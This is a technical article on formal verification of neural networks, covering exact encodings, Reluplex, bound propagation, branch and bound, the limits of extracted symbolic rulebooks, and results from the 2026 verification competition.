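# Formal Verification of Neural Networks and the Standing of Extracted Symbolic Rulebooks

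## Background: networks, specifications, proofs and rulebooks

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. The aim comes from software and hardware engineering, where people have long proved that a program or a chip cannot reach a forbidden state. In a separate body of work, researchers extract symbolic rules from a trained network so that a person can follow its numerical computation in words. Such rules are usually much easier to reason about than the network, which raises the question of whether proving the rules safe also verifies the network.

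In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias extracted rules from the type of neural network used in an experimental flight-control system (*Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*). NASA had flown the system on a modified F-15, and the network kept learning during flight, so the usual methods of software assurance did not cover it. Darrah and colleagues compared the input ranges in the rules with the project's written requirements. They also suggested that the rules could be validated with a model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for a violation. On a standard data set of 150 iris flowers, however, the rules and the network agreed on only 82% of the test data, so a property proved of the rules might not have held for the network. For the flight data, they were still working out how to measure the accuracy of the rules.

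### Networks

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the results. These go on to the next layer, and nothing flows back. Much of the verification literature deals with networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network does well on examples.

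Readers can learn very little about what a network computes from its weights alone. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, then puts different weights into the same structure. The new network is close to the maximum for some inputs but not for others. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but at (−5, −5) all three hidden neurons give zero and the output is 0.07 instead of −5.

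A still smaller network, N, can be worked through by hand. It takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Its two hidden neurons match the first layer of the running example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use to explain verification methods. On this domain x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first term is simply x1 + x2. The other term equals x1 − x2 when x1 is the larger input and 0 otherwise, which is the same as max(x1, x2) − x2. Adding the two gives

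N(x1, x2) = x1 + max(x1, x2).

An input is "high" when N's output exceeds 1. When x1 ≥ x2, the output is 2·x1, so the input is high exactly when x1 > 1/2. When x2 > x1, the output is x1 + x2, so the input is high exactly when x1 + x2 > 1. High inputs cover five eighths of the square of possible inputs.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. It usually has the form "for all x in X, the network's output N(x) satisfies P", where X is a set of inputs and P is a condition on the output. Writing a specification is often the hard part. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. People therefore verify requirements they can state, for example that small changes to an image do not change its classification, or that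 a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

A local property applies only near one chosen input. One example for N is that every input within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.2) in each coordinate is high. This holds because x1 is then at least 0.7 and the output at least 1.4. A global property covers the whole input domain. For example, N never exceeds 2, because neither x1 nor max(x1, x2) can exceed 1.

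That one-line argument covers infinitely many inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test covers only the single input the tester chose. If the specification were that N never exceeds 1.9, it would be false, but only about 5% of the square would violate it, and ten tests at random points would all pass about six times in ten. More tests would soon expose this failure, but they would be much less effective against one confined to a tiny region of a space with thousands of dimensions. Testing amounts to a proof only when the domain is finite and small enough to run the network on every input.

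A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input for which the network violates the specification. In practice, verifiers search for some x in X whose output violates P. The verifier refutes the property if it finds such an x and proves it by showing that none exists. For example, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample to "N never exceeds 1.9" because its output is 2. The verifier may also run out of time or stop without a verdict.

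Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, though rounding errors can affect the result for inputs that only just break the specification. A claim of proof usually comes with no such quick check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, which reflect this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

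A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every question it accepts. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, one that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and may contain others. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, explains that if the specification allows everything in this set, it also allows every real output. If the specification forbids part of the set, the verifier cannot tell whether any real output falls in that part. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any specification built from linear inequalities, the usual logical connectives and the quantifiers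 "for all" and "there exists". The proof assumes exact arithmetic and does not guarantee that the algorithm will finish in a reasonable time.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a finite set of if-then rules, a decision tree or an automaton (a machine with finitely many states) extracted from a trained network to describe its behaviour. A typical rule might be "if x1 and x5 are true and x2 is false, then class A". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first extraction method to 1988. Rules are extracted mainly because people in medicine, finance and safety engineering have to answer for decisions that a network helps them make, and a page of rules is easier to inspect than a matrix of weights. Rules can also reveal unnoticed patterns in the data, or show that a decision depends on something it should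 not. They are also attractive for verification because logicians and software engineers already have good tools for reasoning about rules.

Here is a rulebook for N; call it R.

- If x1 > 1/2, the input is high.
- If x1 ≤ 1/2, the input is not high.

The usual measure of how well a rulebook matches its network is fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the two give the same answer. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares the rules with the true answers. R is short, and its fidelity would be about 87.5% on test inputs spread evenly over the square. Perfect agreement is sometimes possible but requires a longer rulebook. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose full rule list always agrees with the network. Shortened versions of the list are easier to read but have lower fidelity.

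### Four meanings of "globally consistent"

A claim that a network or its rulebook is "globally consistent" can mean at least four different things.

| Meaning | What must hold | On the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Global property | For every input x in the domain, N(x) satisfies P | N never exceeds 2: true |
| Relational property | For all inputs x and x′ related in a stated way, N(x) and N(x′) fit together as required | Raising x1 never lowers N: true. Swapping x1 and x2 never changes N: false |
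| Consistent rule set | Some network could obey all the rules at once | R is consistent |
| Equivalence | For every input in the domain, the rulebook and N give the same answer | R and N are not equivalent |

Relational properties, also called hyperproperties, need their own row because no single input can violate them. Refuting the claim about swapping takes a pair of inputs, such as (0.9, 0.4) with output 1.8 and (0.4, 0.9) with output 1.3. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) focuses mainly on global robustness, a requirement on how the network treats any two inputs that are close together. A relational property can also compare two different networks, in which case the specification must define what counts as the same answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes between outputs that are numerically close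 and outputs that lead to the same predicted class. R gives only "high" or "not high", so the relevant comparison for R is by class.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines consistent and exhaustive rule sets, where each rule has the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)): if the input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets condition ψ. For a network with one input, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x lies between −1 and 1, the output is 1" are inconsistent, because at x = 0 the output would have to be both 0 and 1. A rule set is exhaustive if it permits at most one output for every input. These two rules are not exhaustive either, because they do not restrict the output at x = 2.

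If extracted rules contradict each other, the extraction went wrong, because a network gives one output for each input and so at least one of the rules must be false of it. Consistent rules can also be false of the trained network, because consistency requires only that *some* network could satisfy them. For example, R is consistent, since the network 2·ReLU(x1) satisfies both of its rules. R also settles "high" or "not high" for every input, so it is exhaustive as far as those two answers go. Yet at (0.4, 0.9) R gives "not high", while N = 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which is high. This disagreement extends over a triangle that makes up one eighth of the square.

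Researchers also use the same words in other ways, which adds to the confusion. In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "consistency" to measure whether the rules' predictions stay the same when the network is retrained. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) call a rule globally consistent when it agrees with the model's predictions on past data. This property is useful for explaining a credit decision, but it is weaker than equivalence because it doesn't establish what the model does with an applicant unlike any in the records.

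### Where symbolic reasoning can stand

Logic can enter the verification of a network in three places, and they support quite different conclusions.

A verifier can work directly on the network by translating its weights and activation functions into formulas and reasoning about them. A proof is then about the function the network computes, at least in exact arithmetic.

Verification can work on a rulebook that stands in for the network. Suppose the safety requirement for N is that no input with x1 ≤ 1/2 may be high. One of the two rules in R is this requirement, so the proof about R is trivial, but N breaks the requirement at (0.4, 0.9). Testing can easily miss such a gap between rulebook and network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) wrote a small symbolic program to explain how part of a language model chooses a closing quotation mark. The program matched all the examples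 used to fit or select it. A solver, software that decides whether a set of logical constraints can hold together, then compared the program with a simplified stand-in for that part of the model and found an input on which the two differed. On that input, the original part of the model matched the stand-in.

The designer can also build the rules into the system, so that they help produce its behaviour instead of describing it afterwards. Somani did this too, replacing part of a model the size of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) with a symbolic program and verifying the resulting mechanism on 1,280 listed prompts. Somani states that the proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. The verification tool *BehaVerify* (2026) handles a different kind of hybrid, a behaviour tree in which some leaves consult a neural network. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions of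 the kind used to control robots. In the mode its developers used for their experiments, the tool runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and writes the outputs into the model as a table. A model checker then examines the tree and table together. The table is in effect a rulebook that agrees with the network on every input. This works because the inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits. N takes real numbers, so no finite table could list all its inputs.

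## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A trained ReLU network already consists of formulas. Its weighted sums are linear equations, and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. A verifier applies algebra and logic to these formulas, so the premises of its proofs are the trained weights themselves.

The small network N illustrates the main methods. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is N = h1 + h2. Suppose the specification is that N never exceeds 2.2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This holds because N's largest output on those inputs is 2, but a verifier has to derive it from the weights.

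### Exact encodings

A ReLU neuron turns its weighted sum z into y = max(z, 0). Its phase is active when z is positive, which makes y = z, and inactive when z is negative, which makes y = 0. The range of inputs often determines the phase in advance. Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z over that range. If l ≥ 0, then y = z for every input, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0 for every input. In either case the neuron is stable, and one linear equation describes it. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both phases and the neuron is unstable. In N, the sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 is stable. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 is unstable.

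Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable neuron with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z as well, y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z rules out positive z. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and y that the neuron can produce.

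The verifier encodes the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It then adds the limits on the input and the negation of the specification. For N, it checks whether there are values of x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and matching values for the neurons, such that h1 + h2 > 2.2. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The method also works for other functions made of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers, and for any specification that combines linear conditions with "and" and "or".

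Verification is difficult because each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible phase combinations, so 300 unstable neurons allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones choosing phases for as long as possible. It extends simplex, a standard procedure for deciding whether a set of linear equations and bounds can all be satisfied at once. Simplex starts with every variable at zero and repeatedly corrects values that lie outside their bounds, rearranging the equations when a correction requires it. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when it finds a violation that cannot be corrected, which proves that there is no solution.

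Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the weighted sum that goes in and one for the value that comes out. It lets the two disagree for a while and treats the disagreement as one more thing to repair. In the worked example that Katz and colleagues give, a network with a single input v adds ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search runs as follows:

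1. All values start at zero, so the output is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The hidden neurons now have to supply 0.5, so the value coming out of ReLU(v) becomes 0.5.
3. The value going into ReLU(v) is still 0, which breaks the ReLU, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 as well.
4. This value has to equal v, so v becomes 0.5.
5. The value going into ReLU(−v) has to become −0.5. The value coming out is 0, which is already correct.

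Every constraint now holds, and v = 0.5 answers the question. Reluplex did not have to guess any neuron's phase.

Repairs sometimes keep undoing each other, so after five repairs to the same neuron, the version of Reluplex that Katz and colleagues tested would split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches, which can settle whether other neurons are active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. When the search reaches a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

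The method was tested on networks with 300 ReLUs each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Checking one property of one network took about 50 hours and 548,496 splits, nested at most 50 deep. That is a lot of computing for a small network, but far less than checking all 2^300 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs would take.

### Why the worst case is hard

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof, confirming the result. They study whether some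 input that meets given linear conditions leads to an output that meets others. In verification, the output conditions describe forbidden behaviour, so a "yes" answer means that the network violates its specification.

Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate for a "yes", but they did not show that such an input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of phases, one for each ReLU. Once the phases are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can solve these in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The same argument also proves the limit on the number of digits that Katz and colleagues had not shown.

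The other half of the proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula like this one can be true:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network can then play the part of the logical connectives:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
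- "and" adds up the values of the clauses, and the specification asks for a total equal to the number of clauses.

The ReLU keeps the value of "or" at 1 whether one, two or three of its inputs are true. If every variable in the example is false, the three clauses have the values 0, 1 and 1, which total 2, so this assignment fails. If X1 and X2 are true, all three clauses have the value 1 and the total is 3, whatever X0 and X3 are. The formula can be true exactly when the network can output 3 on inputs that are all 0 or 1.

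Networks also accept inputs such as 0.4, and the construction has to exclude these. Katz and colleagues added a piece of network for the purpose, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let through values that it should have blocked. Their replacement is

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The specification requires it to be zero for every input. With this repair, anyone who had a complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

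Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains just as hard even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard when each weight and constant can take only three values: zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number.

This worst-case result gives good reason to expect that every complete verifier will be very slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones people train. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. Stable neurons need no case split, so the difficulty of a question depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network.

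Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect by testing whether small changes to an image could change the answer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they calculated l and u only for those small changes, the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and explored about two cases. When they calculated l and u for all possible images, the bounds were looser, and the averages for the same network and question rose to 58 seconds and about 650 cases, not counting an hour of preparation.

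### Bounding the output

Because tight bounds save so much work, most verifiers begin by calculating an over-approximation of what the network can output.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound and passes these bounds through the network layer by layer. In N, x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1], so N lies in [0, 3]. The bound is sound but loose. N could reach 3 only if h1 were 2, which requires x1 = x2 = 1, and h2 were 1, which requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same inputs.

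Zonotopes do keep such a record. A zonotope expresses every quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared variables ε1, ε2 and so on, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built a verifier called DeepZ on this kind of approximation. For N, the calculation starts with

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1
x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε2

and weighted sums carry over exactly:

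x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2
x1 − x2 = 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2

Stable neurons also cause no loss, so h1 = x1 + x2. An unstable neuron bends at zero, and a zonotope cannot follow the bend. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line joins the ends of the graph. A new variable then covers the space between them. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) writes the result as

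y = λ·z + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = −u·l / (2·(u − l)).

For h2, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Adding the two neurons gives

h2 = 0.25 + 0.25·ε1 − 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3
N = 1.25 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3

The multipliers in the last line add up to 1.25, so N lies in [0, 2.5]. Intervals could not prove this upper bound, but it still doesn't settle whether N can exceed 2.2. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, get [0, 3] for the same network. Their approximation of h2 uses 0.5 where the standard formula gives 0.25. Their bound is still sound, but it is no tighter than the one from intervals.

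Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that gives each neuron an upper and a lower line, which need not be parallel. The method starts at the output and replaces each neuron by one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the neuron's upper line if the neuron pushes the output up and the lower line if it pushes the output down. In N, the upper line for h2 is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so

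N ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2.5. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, which can't be split into linear pieces. In 2018, it could bound the outputs of a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The lower line leaves some freedom, because any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a refinement called α-CROWN, which adjusts these slopes by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible. N shows how much the slope can matter. Suppose the specification is that N is never less than 2·x1. Replacing h2 by α·(x1 − x2) gives

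N − 2·x1 ≥ (1 − α)·(x2 − x1).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square of possible inputs is −(1 − α). A slope of α = 0 gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the property, but a slope of α = 1 raises the bound to 0, which proves it without any split.

Deeper networks need bounds for every layer, because the lines for a neuron depend on its l and u. LeCates and Wu first use a quick pass of interval arithmetic to find the neurons that might be unstable, then tighten the bounds on those neurons with CROWN before bounding the output. Loose bounds in an early layer would loosen the bounds in later layers and make stable neurons there look unstable.

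No choice of slope improves the limit of 2.2. At (1, 1), x1 − x2 is zero and so is h2, but a straight line that stays above the ReLU from −1 to 1 must be at least 0.5 at zero. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, discuss this general limit on methods that approximate one neuron at a time. Bounds that link several neurons can overcome it but take more computation, so Shmuel and Katz calculate them only for a few neurons that look likely to matter. When they added this to Marabou, an established verifier, it solved 49% more of their test problems.

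### Branch and bound

The other way past the limit is to split the problem. Branch and bound computes bounds on the output. If these leave the property undecided, it splits on an unstable neuron and repeats the process on each part. In N, only h2 is unstable, so the split is on the sign of x1 − x2.

- **x1 ≥ x2.** The neuron is active and h2 = x1 − x2. The output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
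- **x1 ≤ x2.** The neuron is inactive and h2 = 0. The output is x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so N never exceeds 2, and therefore never exceeds 2.2.

In a larger network, a split usually leaves other neurons unstable. The verifier drops the parts in which the bound already proves the property and splits the others again. If it fixes all the phases in one part, the network is linear there and a linear program gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete, although the number of parts can grow exponentially. In practice, splitting on one neuron often helps with others, because tighter bounds on that neuron can make neurons in later layers stable.

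Sometimes the verifier also has to use the condition that defines a part. For example, to prove that N is never less than 2·x1 when x1 ≤ x2, it must show that N − 2·x1, which equals x2 − x1 in that part, is never negative. That expression is negative on half of the square, so the proof needs the condition x1 ≤ x2 to exclude that half. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, builds such conditions into its linear bounds while it branches. On smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming, so it often combines the exact encoding with the bounds.

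A verifier can look for counterexamples at the same time. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as a search for the smallest safety margin, which for N is the smallest value of 2.2 − N. Before the split, the linear bound shows that this margin is at least −0.3. Running the network at (1, 1) gives an output of 2, so the smallest margin is at most 0.2. The property is still undecided, because the smallest margin could be negative or positive. After the split, the lower limit rises to 0.2, which closes the gap and proves the property. *E-Globe* narrows the gap from both sides. To find promising inputs, it solves an optimisation problem that represents every ReLU exactly, so the solutions correspond to real runs of the network.

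When a property is false, this can save most of the work. One of the two rules in the rulebook R states that no input with x1 ≤ 1/2 is high, meaning that N does not exceed 1 there. For these inputs, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1/2, and the linear bound on N is

(4/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 + 1/3.

This bound is largest at (0.5, 1), where it equals 5/3. Running N at that point gives 1.5, which is a counterexample to the rule, so the verifier needs no split. The bound alone would not refute the rule, because N might be well below it.

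### What each verdict means

A proof applies to one set of weights, one set of inputs and one specification. The proof that N stays below 2.2 does not cover an input of (3, 0), where N outputs 6, or the network after further training. LeCates and Wu note that current tools use floating-point arithmetic, so the tools' guarantees hold only up to rounding.

A property can be refuted even if violations are rare or harmless. Katz and colleagues checked whether the collision-avoidance networks could ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 networks, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the specification was stricter than safety required.

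Rounding also affects refutations. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran each reported counterexample through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the specification only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

"Unknown" does not count for or against the property. The limit of 2.2 was undecided before the split even though it was true, and a limit of 1.9 would also have been undecided from the bound of 2.5 alone. The bound is still proved, so it is enough for a user who can accept an output of 2.5. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier that ran out of time can settle more questions if it runs for longer. A verifier that calculates one fixed over-approximation will return the same "unknown" every time unless it is given tighter bounds or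 a split.

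## What has been certified, and for networks of what size

In practice, a verifier's reach depends on what it can prove or disprove in minutes or hours. The best public record of this is the annual verification competition, held since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the number of benchmarks rose from 25 to 30.

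### The 2026 competition

Each "instance" in the competition consists of one network, one specification and a time limit. Researchers propose sets of related instances as benchmarks, and the entrants vote on them. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the entrants supported, with 3,373 instances in total. The organisers ran the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and the winning tool used a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

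The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400.

Vibecheck took second place, with 2,279 points and 3,108 settled instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines methods that other verifiers already used, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, two verifiers with several years of published work. It received no penalties, but this shows only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to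 one of its proofs.

The 94% figure describes the benchmark instances and can't be assumed to hold for the questions people might have about real networks. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and the winner settled all of those. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. On the other hand, the people who assembled several of the image benchmarks removed the easiest cases.

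The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, show that most of the false properties were easy to refute, but most of the proofs needed heavier methods. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are too loose. Without any branching, it found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many.

### Collision avoidance

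The best-known benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the distance between two aircraft, their relative directions and their speeds. Each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

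Each of the ten properties sets a range for every input, so it covers a region of possible situations. One forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. The winning tool often needed only about two seconds. The proofs cover single pieces of advice, not whole encounters between aircraft.

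### Image classifiers

The usual specification for image classifiers is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for every image in which each colour value differs from the original by at most some radius. Colour values have 256 levels, so a radius of 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one level.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark tests two networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, on small photographs in 100 classes. Given 100 seconds per image, the winner proved robustness for 127 of 200 images, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 undecided. On TinyImageNet, a similar benchmark with 200 classes, it proved robustness for 139 images, found counterexamples for 38 and left 23 undecided. Both benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the share of proofs among all test images would be higher.

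The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 VGG16 instances, which covered changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 colour values.

Some benchmarks use perturbations with a physical meaning. In MetaRoom, the perturbation is a camera movement in an indoor scene, and the winner settled 99 of 100 instances. However, the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than those of any moving robot.

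### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

The winner's results on six benchmarks show little relation between the size of a network and the difficulty of verifying it.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
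| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The comparison is rough because time limits differ and some benchmarks exclude easy cases. Even so, the winner did worst on the vision transformers, although VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters. The transformers account for 77 of the 209 instances it failed to settle.

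One reason is that zonotopes and linear bounds lose precision only at the activation functions, while most parameters belong to weighted sums. About nine tenths of VGG16's parameters are in its last three layers, which contain only 8,192 ReLUs. The number of inputs matters too. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges into small pieces and bound the network's output on each piece separately.

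A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes exactly the same outputs. This makes a property of the network harder to verify without changing whether the property holds.

Larger networks take more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. The calculation needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. Their method saves memory, but in deeper networks it had to use interval arithmetic for some of the layers. In one network with six hidden layers, this shifted the final bounds by more than 700, leaving them sound but probably useless. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also found that once branch and bound begins, the adjustable slopes stored for each neuron take up more memory than the weights.

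### Certified accuracy

To judge a classifier overall rather than on single images, researchers use certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the chosen radius alters the answer. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unchanged.

Ladner and colleagues give both figures for six recent networks. The networks come from certified training, which also calculates bounds on the outputs for all small changes to an image and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

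| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

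In the first row, the network misclassifies 1,646 of the 10,000 images without any perturbation. The verifier proved robustness for 6,604 and ran out of time on 658. The network classifies the remaining 1,092 correctly, but each has a counterexample within the radius. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

For the wider network at the same radius, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. Its certified accuracy is lower, but it may be more robust, and the verifier could not determine whether it is. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks added up to about 35 days of computing.

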